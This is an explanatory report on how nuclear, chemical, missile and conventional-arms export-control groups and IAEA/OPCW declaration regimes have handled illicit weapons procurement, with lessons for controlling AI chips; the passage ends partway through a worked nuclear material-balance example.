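# Supplier export-control groups and universal declaration regimes: how each dealt with illicit weapons procurement, and what carries over to AI chips

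## Background: refusing to sell and requiring declarations

States have set up two kinds of institution to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. In a supplier group, exporting states informally agree on common lists of goods to license or refuse. The four existing groups are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms). A universal declaration regime is a treaty system, open to all states, in which members declare their holdings and activities and accept inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs one for nuclear material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention created one for chemicals. The treaty covering biological weapons has no inspectorate.

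Both kinds of institution exist because weapons programmes usually depend on imports. Beck and Gahlaut, in *Creating a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written in 2003, pointed out that Iraq had bought most of the materials and technology for its weapons programmes, directly or through front companies. Theft and smuggling mattered less. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, described how the rocket programmes of Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India in the late 1970s relied on parts, know-how and manufacturing technology from a small number of mostly industrialised countries. In 1980 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that a buyer could acquire American missile technology one component at a time, through ordinary commercial licences.

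Governments cannot ban this trade outright, because most of the goods also have civil uses. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit uses nearly the same technology as a ballistic missile. When the United States proposed missile controls to its closest allies in the 1980s, it took about 18 months to persuade all of them that the controls also had to cover space launchers.

AI chips, the processors built for training and running large AI models, pose the same problem because a hospital or a weapons laboratory can use the same chip. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that the United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China since 2018, often beyond what the supplier groups' lists cover, while no treaty requires states to declare the chips they hold. The older institutions' record is the best available evidence of how well refusing to sell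 works by itself and what declarations might add.

### Terms

A dual-use item is a good or technology with both civil and weapons uses. Diversion means moving a declared or licensed item to a forbidden use, user or place. Illicit procurement means buying controlled goods for a weapons programme by deception or through unlicensed channels. The two differ in when the wrongdoing occurs. A factory that imports a machine honestly and gives it to the army two years later has diverted it, while a buyer who lies about the customer on the order form has committed illicit procurement before the machine ships.

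Some of the most damaging purchases fit neither term, because no rule yet covered the goods and sellers had no licence to apply for. According to the Australia Group's *History*, a United Nations team found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained at least some of the precursors (chemicals used to make a weapon agent) through legitimate trade.

An activity is declared if the state has reported it to the inspecting body. Inspectors can check a declared store of uranium against its records and find nothing missing while an undeclared plant runs elsewhere. According to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), safeguards verify that states do not divert declared nuclear material, and export controls keep materials and equipment out of non-peaceful use. But exporters see only the goods they handle, so both they and the inspectors can miss a hidden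 plant that uses home-made or unlisted parts.

### Treaties that require declarations

The United States kept its atomic technology secret until President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953 opened the way to civil exports. That decision to trade led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that they stayed peaceful. Stewart (2025) recounts in *Finally a functional regime* that Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS without any safeguards, in part because the two countries had agreed the transfer before the agency existed. The IAEA now has about 180 member states.

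The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) made checking a general duty. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, had brought the number of nuclear powers to five, and governments feared that a dozen or more would follow. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. About 190 states belong, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

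The NPT also contains a rule for sellers. Article III.2 forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under a Swiss professor named Claude Zangger, to settle what it meant. They produced the first trigger list, which names nuclear items that may be exported only if the recipient is under safeguards. The group, now called the Zangger Committee, still meets and has 39 members, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), a collection of official documents. The nuclear system has therefore combined the two approaches almost from the start, with a group of exporters working out what the duty in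 a universal treaty covered.

A full ban on chemical weapons took longer. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but left states free to make and store them. Iraq's gas attacks during its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 showed how little a ban on use could achieve alone, and the end of the Cold War made a broader treaty possible. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans the weapons, requires states to destroy existing stocks and lets the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspect civil industry. The convention has 193 members; Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

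Although membership in the convention is universal, the work of declaring activities and receiving inspectors in civil plants falls on about a third of members. Each year members must declare their past activities involving scheduled chemicals, which are those on the convention's three lists. For 2025 the OPCW (2026) counted 66 states with activities to declare and six more that filed declarations reporting none.

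### The Cold War embargo and the four supplier groups

Export-control groups are older than either treaty. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to keep military and advanced civil technology from the Soviet bloc. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, notes that COCOM's successor, unlike COCOM, does not target any region or group of states. COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc dissolved, and its 17 members closed it on 31 March 1994.

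The supplier groups that followed the NPT aimed instead to refuse exports for a particular kind of use, whoever the buyer was. The first was the Nuclear Suppliers Group. On 18 May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, made using technology from Canada and the United States. India had never joined the NPT. Nor had some important exporters, including France, so a committee tied to the treaty could not bind them. Stewart, working from British archives, traces the idea of a new group to a discussion that July between the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, and his planning staff. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London in 1975, and an enlarged group of 15 published its guidelines in 1978.

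The group then stopped meeting until 1991. Stewart attributes the pause mainly to France's refusal to make inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear material a condition of sale, and to changed priorities in Washington. British officials knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying dual-use goods that no list covered, but with the group not meeting they had no forum to raise this with the other suppliers, and ad hoc controls took several years. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which had bought heavily from Western firms. In 1992 the group added a dual-use list and adopted the condition that France had resisted. It now has 48 members.

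The Australia Group was formed in response to the 1984 findings on Iraq. Several countries had reacted by restricting exports of chemicals they each chose separately, and buyers soon tried to exploit the differences between the national lists. Australia proposed a meeting to align the lists, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes how later shocks widened its scope. Members tightened their controls after it emerged in the late 1980s that a network of Western companies had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and in 1991 they extended the controls to biological weapons.

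No single event led to the missile group. American officials grew worried in the late 1970s because the countries building their own rockets were also pursuing nuclear programmes. President Reagan ordered a policy of restraint in a directive of 30 November 1982, and on 16 April 1987 the seven largest Western economies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). At first it covered missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead and the shortest distance that would matter in the Middle East. In 1993 its members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR's *Our Mission* puts membership at 35.

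COCOM's members wanted a replacement for it, and their talks led to the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where they met. Russia and several of its former allies joined the talks in 1995, and the arrangement began in July 1996 with 33 founding members, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. It covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, which do not include China. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 2000s, but its applications to the other three groups stalled because members had doubts about its exports.

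None of the four groups rests on a treaty. Each state issues or refuses licences under its own law, and the groups change their lists only by consensus, so one member can block a change. Russia belongs to every group except the Australia Group, and SIPRI reports that it has been vetoing additions to their lists. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey of 2025, found that the groups still managed small updates, while a growing number of states added the blocked items to their own national lists. McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* acknowledges that some excluded states see the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel that denies them peaceful nuclear technology. Stewart found that members were already worried in the 1970s about looking like a cartel.

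### Four meanings of "stopped"

Arguments about these institutions often go wrong because people use "stopped" to mean different things. A government may refuse a hundred orders from a weapons programme that still finishes its weapon, and inspectors may expose a programme that export refusals never slowed. Four separate tests avoid this confusion: whether someone denied the purchase, whether the programme was delayed, whether outsiders detected it in time, and whether the state reversed it.

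Denial is the easiest result to define. A company or licensing office turns down an order, and the goods do not leave. It is also weak evidence about the buyer's weapons programme, since the buyer may find another seller, accept a poorer substitute, or buy the parts and build the refused item at home. That last route prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list of 1992. According to the group's official history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, a state inside the NPT had pursued a clandestine programme by acquiring dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build items on the trigger list. Denials are also hard to count from outside. Beck and Gahlaut cite a US General Accounting Office audit, which found that the United States had failed to report to its partners any of 27 refusals under the Australia Group between 1996 and 2001.

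Judging how much the controls delayed a programme requires an estimate of how fast it would have gone without them, which nobody can observe. Bowen concluded that the missile regime had slowed proliferation "dramatically" in its first decade by making missiles more expensive and more politically damaging to build. That conclusion calls for caution about the early years, because he also reports that in the winter of 1987–88 many West European firms were found to be supplying Argentina's Condor II rocket, although several of their governments belonged to the regime. Shortages of money or engineers can also slow a programme, and the controls should not get credit for that delay. Delay is worth most when the time gained is put to use. Beck and Gahlaut compare export controls to a finger in a dike, useful while reinforcements are on the way.

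Detection counts only if it comes while other states can still act. The world learned of India's device from the explosion, and the UN team confirmed Iraq's chemical weapons after Iraqi forces had fired them. Both discoveries led to new controls but came too late to prevent the test or the attacks. Inspectors, customs officers, intelligence services and defectors can all expose a programme, so a fair comparison has to credit whichever one did.

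Reversal means that a state gives up a weapons programme it already has and lets others confirm it. The government makes that decision, often under pressure from war or sanctions, so an institution may contribute little to it. A declaration regime can add proof that the programme is gone, though the proof may be incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The government that made the declaration fell in December 2024, and its successor has cooperated with the OPCW. On 24 May 2026, the OPCW's head reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment (Australia Group, 2026).

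## How supplier groups control exports

Members of a supplier group deny goods by refusing individual licence applications. They agree on lists of controlled goods, on conditions of sale and on a duty to tell each other about refusals, but each government decides the applications it receives.

### One order, from control list to refusal

Suppose a Dutch company makes high-precision machine tools, which can shape metal parts for both cars and weapons. A trading firm in a country outside the supplier groups orders two for a factory that supposedly makes engine parts.

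The company first checks whether a control list covers the machine. Governments write the groups' lists into national law, and the European Union merges the lists of all four groups into a single annex. Exporters always need a licence for goods in the annex, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by AEB, which sells export-control software. The controls also cover goods in transit, brokers and technical assistance (European Commission, 2025).

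Some control lists leave officials more room for judgement than others. The Nuclear Suppliers Group created its dual-use list in response to Iraq's purchases. That list describes each item in narrow technical terms and covers only goods that members consider "significant" and "controllable". The group's trigger list gives examples of equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear work, which governments have to interpret. Both descriptions come from the group's official account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Australia Group keeps five lists, covering precursor chemicals, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens. Brockmann points out that it also publishes the factors its members weigh before adding an item, so outsiders have some idea of what it may add next.

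The machine in the example is on the nuclear dual-use list, so the company applies to its government for a licence. Officials ask whether the machines suit the buyer's stated use, whether the buyer has a record of illegal purchases, and whether the government of the buyer's country supports non-proliferation. They also ask for an end-use statement, in which the factory declares what the machines are for and where they will stand, and promises not to use them, or copies of them, for a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant. A dishonest buyer will readily sign it, but the statement still gives officials claims they can check, such as whether the factory exists, and gives prosecutors written evidence of the lie.

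For goods on the trigger list, the buyer's government must give formal assurances, not just the company. For especially sensitive goods, such as uranium enrichment equipment, that government must also promise not to pass them to a third country without the exporting government's consent.

Suppose the Dutch officials conclude that an engine-parts factory does not need such precision. They refuse the licence, and their government notifies the other members of the group. The trading firm then tries a Japanese manufacturer. Officials in Tokyo find the Dutch notice and must consult the Dutch government before they approve the sale, under the no-undercut rule that the group adopted with its dual-use list in 1992. They may still approve it afterwards, but the Dutch can first explain what made them suspicious, and the Dutch company has some assurance that a rival will not simply pick up the order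 it lost. The rule depends on governments sending the notices. When Washington kept its refusals from its Australia Group partners, they could not know which sales to consult it about.

The buyer may instead order a simpler machine that no list covers, which the exporter could ordinarily ship without a licence. A catch-all control requires a licence if the exporter knows or suspects a weapons use, or if the government has warned the exporter of one. The nuclear group adopted a catch-all rule at its 2004 plenary in Göteborg, and the Australia Group has one too. Such rules cover goods that a fixed list misses, but an exporter who has no suspicion and has received no warning can still lawfully ship. Two governments with different intelligence may also treat the same order differently without breaking their promises to the group.

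Every step depends on a licensing office that can enforce the rules. The A.Q. Khan network found weak points in Malaysia, which was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in South Africa, which was a member. In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to set up and enforce its own export controls.

### Where the groups differ

The Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches the toughest condition to a sale. Under the Zangger Committee's older rule, a state outside the NPT could buy a reactor if it accepted inspection of that reactor and the material in it, even if it also ran an uninspected plant of its own. The Nuclear Suppliers Group ended this in 1992 by requiring full-scope safeguards, which means that a state without nuclear weapons must have all its nuclear material under inspection before any significant new sale of trigger-list goods.

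Members later added rules for buyers that accept inspection but still cannot be trusted. In 1994 they agreed that a government should approve a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer has signed. In 2005 they set up a procedure for suspending nuclear sales to countries that break their safeguards agreements, although each government still decides whether to suspend. Full-scope safeguards are still not a condition for dual-use goods, so a car factory in a country that has not accepted them can buy a machine tool if the licensing office believes the stated use.

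The missile and chemical groups have no inspection condition of this kind. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime apply a strong presumption against exporting complete rockets above the regime's range and payload thresholds, even for a civil space programme. They judge less sensitive items case by case. Australia Group members weigh each export application against a common set of factors.

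The Wassenaar Arrangement is the loosest of the four groups by design. Under its predecessor, COCOM, a company needed every member government's consent to sell an embargoed computer to the Soviet bloc, so Washington could block a French or Japanese sale. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement* recounts that the 17 COCOM members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed to keep applying their restrictions until they had one. COCOM's atomic energy list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The new arrangement dropped the veto, which had suited an alliance with a common adversary, as Russia was to be a member.

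Each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to allow a sale. Members report certain refusals to each other, but without a no-undercut rule, a refusal does not bind the others. A government that approves a sale another member refused in the past three years has up to 60 days to tell the others, and the goods may have left by then. Electronics and computers are on Wassenaar's list, so the goods closest to AI chips have had the weakest coordination.

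### The group as a cartel

Economists call a group of sellers who agree to hold back supply a cartel. Commercial cartels do this to raise prices, while supplier groups do it for security, though the Nuclear Suppliers Group denies having any mechanism for limiting supply. Its members still face the problem that breaks up commercial cartels, because each could profit by selling while the others refuse.

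This invented example shows when a government would give in to the temptation to sell. Three countries make a machine that a weapons programme needs. The buyer wants one machine and will order it from the first country that agrees, which will earn a profit of $10 million. Each government values keeping the machine from the buyer at $15 million, but gets that benefit only if all three refuse. Each thinks the other two are each 90 per cent likely to refuse.

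A government that sells earns $10 million but loses the security benefit, which is worth $15 million. A government that refuses keeps that benefit only if the other two suppliers also refuse. If each of them has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that both do is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Refusing is therefore worth 0.81 × $15 million, or $12.15 million, which is more than the sale would earn, so the government refuses. With *n* suppliers, refusing is worth $15 million × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which falls with each additional supplier.

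| Suppliers | Chance that all the others refuse | Value of refusing | Choice if selling is worth $10m | Choice if selling is worth $8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | $12.15m | refuse | refuse |
| 4 | 73% | $10.94m | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | 66% | $9.84m | sell | refuse |
| 6 | 59% | $8.86m | sell | refuse |
| 7 | 53% | $7.97m | sell | sell |

With five suppliers, the government sells, even though it wants to keep the buyer from getting the goods as much as before. The other governments can make the same calculation. Once they suspect each other of making it, none has reason to keep believing the 90 per cent figure, and the agreement can collapse faster than the table suggests.

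Notices and consultation make each government more confident that the others are refusing sales, and they expose a government that sells. Exposure can cost that government its partners' trust or some of its access to their technology. If that loss is equivalent to $2 million, selling is worth only $8 million and the agreement holds with up to six suppliers, as the last column of the table shows. The loss is not always large. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors and justified the sale on safety grounds. Most other members of the nuclear group considered it a breach of the guidelines, but Russia kept its seat.

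One unreliable supplier outside the group does more harm than several reliable members inside it. Suppose the three original suppliers, with the $2 million penalty in place, face a fourth supplier outside the group that is as likely to sell as to refuse. For each member, the chance that all the others refuse drops to about 40 per cent. Refusing is then worth only about $6.1 million, so each member would rather sell. This is the case for recruiting new suppliers, even awkward ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven governments in 1975. *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, a 2007 SIPRI study by Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, counted 45.

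Refusals also raise what the buyer will pay. If the buyer offers a profit of $13 million, even the original three suppliers are better off selling, because refusing is worth only $12.15 million to each of them.

Real groups are sturdier than this example, which treats a refusal as useless once anyone else sells. A refusal still helps if it forces the buyer to accept a worse machine or wait two years for it. A government within range of the finished weapon may also refuse whatever its rivals do. But the direction of the result does not depend on the invented numbers. Restraint is easiest when a few governments make the goods and can watch each other, and harder when the technology spreads to countries that never made the promise.

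### Consensus and the Russian veto

Supplier groups decide by consensus, so every new member gains the power to block decisions. Governments would be unlikely to promise to restrict their own exporters if other states could add items to the control list over their objection.

In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, technical experts study proposed changes to the lists, a consultative group debates them between plenaries, and the annual plenary has overall responsibility. The group has no secretariat, so Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its records and the United States runs its information system. According to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), list updates follow each annual plenary. The Australia Group can move a little faster, since a meeting of licensing and policy officials can usually change the lists without going back to the plenary. It sometimes uses a silence procedure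 between meetings, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline. Members can agree many changes by consensus when nobody wants to obstruct them. Between 2010 and 2013, the nuclear group reviewed its lists in full and agreed 54 amendments.

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it and the governments arming Ukraine were still bound by the same consensus rule. The EU soon treated Russia as a target of export controls as well as a fellow member. In 2022 the EU removed Russia from the destinations that companies may supply under its general licences, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

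The groups kept meeting. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) records a plenary that December, the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, and reports progress on the control lists. The nuclear group held plenaries in 2023, 2024 and 2025. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), a speech the Argentine diplomat gave on the group's behalf at the NPT review conference in May 2026, reports that members made some changes to both lists after each plenary. In 2024 they finished a five-year review of the rules on enrichment technology and left them unchanged. In 2025, the group's fiftieth year, they reaffirmed the guidelines and held a seminar with African states that apply them or are considering it. Tropepi did not mention Ukraine or any blocked proposal.

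The changes made at Wassenaar's plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 are a fair sample of what Russia and the Western members can still agree on. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, members revised the entries for lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composite materials. They dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary year.

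For chipmaking and advanced computing, however, like-minded states have gone around the veto. In the EU, they began with national lists. A member state that wants to control an item on its own notifies the Commission, which publishes the entry, and any other member state may then require a licence for the same item. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed entries to the July 2026 compilation.

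When countries keep separate control lists, exporters can ship from whichever country has not yet acted, a weakness that also led to the Australia Group in 1985. To avoid this problem, the EU added items to its common list in 2025 without waiting for the supplier groups. The update covered risks that EU members had endorsed but the groups could not agree on unanimously, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The EU had never done this before, according to law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025). The added items have their own series of code numbers, in the 500s, which distinguishes them from entries that the groups agreed.

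The next update took effect on 20 November 2026. Under the 500-series codes, AEB lists equipment for extreme-ultraviolet lithography (the process that prints the finest circuits on chips), single-wafer cleaning tools, and a wider range of integrated circuits. Some of the circuits are used for advanced computing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). In its announcement, the Commission cited decisions taken in 2025 by Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the nuclear group, but not the missile group.

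The European Commission says that EU states committed themselves "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement" to control the extra items uniformly. This is legally possible because Wassenaar leaves licensing to each member, so a subset of members can promise each other to control more than its list requires. The United States had taken a similar route in September 2024, when it let exporters ship certain newly controlled quantum and chipmaking items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A state that joins the restriction gets easier trade in return, which gives it a reason to limit its own sales, as the risk of exposure does in the cartel example.

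WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), drawing on an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported that American and European officials had discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024, either by expelling Russia or by carrying on without it. Neither had happened by December 2025, when Russia was still a participating state. Expulsion is awkward because Wassenaar decides by consensus, which gives Russia a say.

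The Australia Group, where Russia has no seat, is a rough test of how much of the paralysis is due to Russia. Brockmann finds that it has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than the other groups, but has made no major reform in ten years, although observers had expected more from members who think so much alike. The possible causes he cites include infrequent meetings, the consensus rule itself and a lack of high-level political support. He adds that new technologies are hard to define for a control list while they are still changing. Removing Russia would probably speed up list changes in the other groups, but it would not solve these other problems.

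Controls adopted by a coalition bind only its members. That may be enough for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which very few countries can supply. The controls are much weaker for goods that Chinese or Russian firms can also make, and when those governments are outside a group, they have no duty to consult anyone about a refusal.

### The dispute over legitimacy

The excluded states that call the nuclear group a cartel complain about both refusals and who decides. In the preface to the study by Anthony and colleagues, Alyson Bailes, then director of SIPRI, asked whether it was still fair, or efficient, to leave control of nuclear trade to "a self-appointed group with a limited, traditional composition". The nuclear group meets in confidence and announces its decisions afterwards. A state outside it may declare that it will follow the guidelines, but the group says the declaration brings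 "no rights or privileges", so the state takes on the duties of a member without a vote on what they are.

The groups' members answer that they serve treaties nearly every state has joined. Article III.2 of the NPT requires sellers to insist on safeguards. In 1995 the treaty's parties endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, three years after the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted that condition. In 2010 they encouraged states to draw on multilaterally agreed guidelines in writing their own export controls, though the text names no supplier group. Group members add that most of them import nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as outsiders. This is a good answer to the charge that the rules favour insiders, at least for trigger-list goods, but it does not address the complaint that outsiders have no say in the rules.

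Critics also cite Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Article X of the biological weapons treaty, which protect peaceful trade in their own fields. They argue that states gave up the weapons in return for access, and that suppliers then added conditions the buyers had never accepted. Members of the supplier groups reply that the right has always been conditional, since Article IV ties it to the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. An early text of the nuclear group's dual-use rules, *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, also disclaims any intention to impede cooperation that would not contribute to a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel plant, and the Australia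 Group's guidelines include a similar promise.

It is hard to establish whether members keep that promise. The nuclear group says, in an account reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that few NPT members have ever been refused listed goods and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. If so, the burden on ordinary buyers is light. But the refusal notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the claim. A count of refusals also leaves out orders that buyers abandoned during a long wait for a licence, and orders they never placed because they expected a refusal.

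China has taken the argument to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Since 2021 it has sponsored three resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, which criticise undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The resolutions are not binding, and most Western governments voted against them. China has an interest in the matter because it belongs to only one of the four groups and is the main target of American chip controls, but the resolutions passed because many developing countries share the grievance. Brockmann treats the criticism as something the Australia Group has to answer, and his remedies include greater transparency and publishing more guidance that outsiders can use.

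The nuclear group's critics have their best example in its exemption for India. The group was founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and its full-scope safeguards condition ruled out trigger-list sales to the country. In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would seek civil nuclear trade, and in September 2008 the members agreed to allow it. India had undertaken to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, place the civil plants under IAEA safeguards, and sign an Additional Protocol, the 1997 model agreement that widens what a state declares and where inspectors may go. It had also made commitments on export controls and on continuing its halt to nuclear testing. In return, members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for its safeguarded civil plants. They report approved trigger-list transfers to one another and discuss the policy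 at every plenary.

Supporters of the exemption argued that it opened Indian reactors to inspection that would otherwise have stayed outside it, and that India was never going to give up its weapons in exchange for fuel. Opponents replied that India had received what NPT members obtained only by renouncing nuclear weapons. They also warned that imported fuel for civil reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. How much that mattered depends on how far a uranium shortage was holding back the weapons programme, which outsiders can only estimate. The exemption more clearly damaged the rule itself. Members had presented full-scope safeguards as a "uniform standard of supply", but after 2008 the standard had a named exception for a country that Washington wanted as a partner.

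China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons and lacks full-scope safeguards. It argued that the sales were covered by an agreement made before it joined the nuclear group. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China insisted that members first settle general criteria for states outside the NPT. The members have discussed the participation of such states for years without reaching agreement. India has since joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, where China is not a member and had no vote on its application.

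## How nuclear safeguards work and what they miss

Under the full-scope safeguards that nuclear suppliers demand of their customers, a state lists all its uranium, plutonium and thorium and reports every change, and IAEA inspectors check these records against the material. The checks can catch false entries about declared sites but are much weaker at finding a plant that the state did not declare.

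### From the first declaration to the yearly conclusion

Nearly every NPT member without nuclear weapons has signed much the same agreement with the IAEA, based on a 1972 model that appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agreement gives the agency the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The states that negotiated the model also limited what inspectors could do. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must keep commercial secrets, and must propose another inspector if the state objects to one.

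The state sets up a national accounting system and, within about a month or two of the agreement taking effect, sends the agency an initial report listing all its nuclear material. It also supplies design information for each plant, which shows where material enters, where it is kept and where it leaves. Inspectors visit to check both. The agency and the state then divide the plants into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure all the nuclear material that goes in or out.

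Regular accounting reports follow, and the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* describes three types. The inventory change report records receipts, shipments and losses. The physical inventory listing records what the operator found after stopping the plant and measuring all the nuclear material in it, usually once a year. The material balance report compares that count with the amount expected from the records.

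Inspectors audit the reports and then check them against the material itself. Fuel for a power reactor comes in assemblies that inspectors can count and identify by serial number. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas are harder to check, because inspectors have to weigh containers, take samples and send them to a laboratory. They cannot measure everything, so they choose items at random.

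Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it, and if the seal is intact when they return, they need not measure the contents again. A camera above a pond of spent fuel records whether anyone has brought in the heavy casks needed to move it. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, inspectors can no longer rely on their last measurement and have to repeat it, although the failure is not evidence of theft. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

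The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state every year. For 2024 it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol in force. It calls this the broader conclusion. For 61 other states with a Protocol, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared. A state can miss the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) attributes Ukraine's failure to receive it to wartime conditions that keep inspectors from some declared material, and notes that the agency found no sign of a weapons concern.

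Some states with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine safeguards work. Under the original version, the state did not have to send an initial report and the IAEA could not carry out verification there. According to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 13 states still had that version in June 2025, twenty years after the agency's Board of Governors decided to replace it. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states.

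### How much material, and how soon

The inspections are meant to detect promptly any diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in the process. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium, but for uranium it depends on the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Each figure has a timeliness goal for how soon after a diversion inspectors should be able to detect it.

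| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | one year |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect a diversion in about the time the state would need to turn the material into weapon components. It assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built the secret workshops it needs, tested the processes and made every non-nuclear part of the weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the passages that set out this assumption. Separated plutonium has the shortest deadline because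 it needs the least further work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's one-month goal for detecting diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium is too long to ensure a timely warning. The agency estimates that metal can be converted into weapon components in days and other pure forms in weeks, so a prepared state could finish before inspectors were due to notice. Critics have also argued for decades that a competent programme needs less plutonium for a weapon than the agency's 8 kg threshold. Lower thresholds and shorter deadlines would require more inspections and more interruptions at plants, which the agency's budget and its members' patience limit. Safeguards on these materials therefore work best as a deterrent. They make it likely that other governments will discover a diversion, but cannot guarantee that they will do so in time to intervene.

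### A worked material balance

The basic calculation compares the material that should be in a plant with the material that the operator finds there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose Neptune, the country on the model forms, has a factory that turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel. The figures below are invented. The last column gives the standard error of each measurement. The true value lies within that distance of the recorded one about two times in three.

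| Entry | Plutonium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
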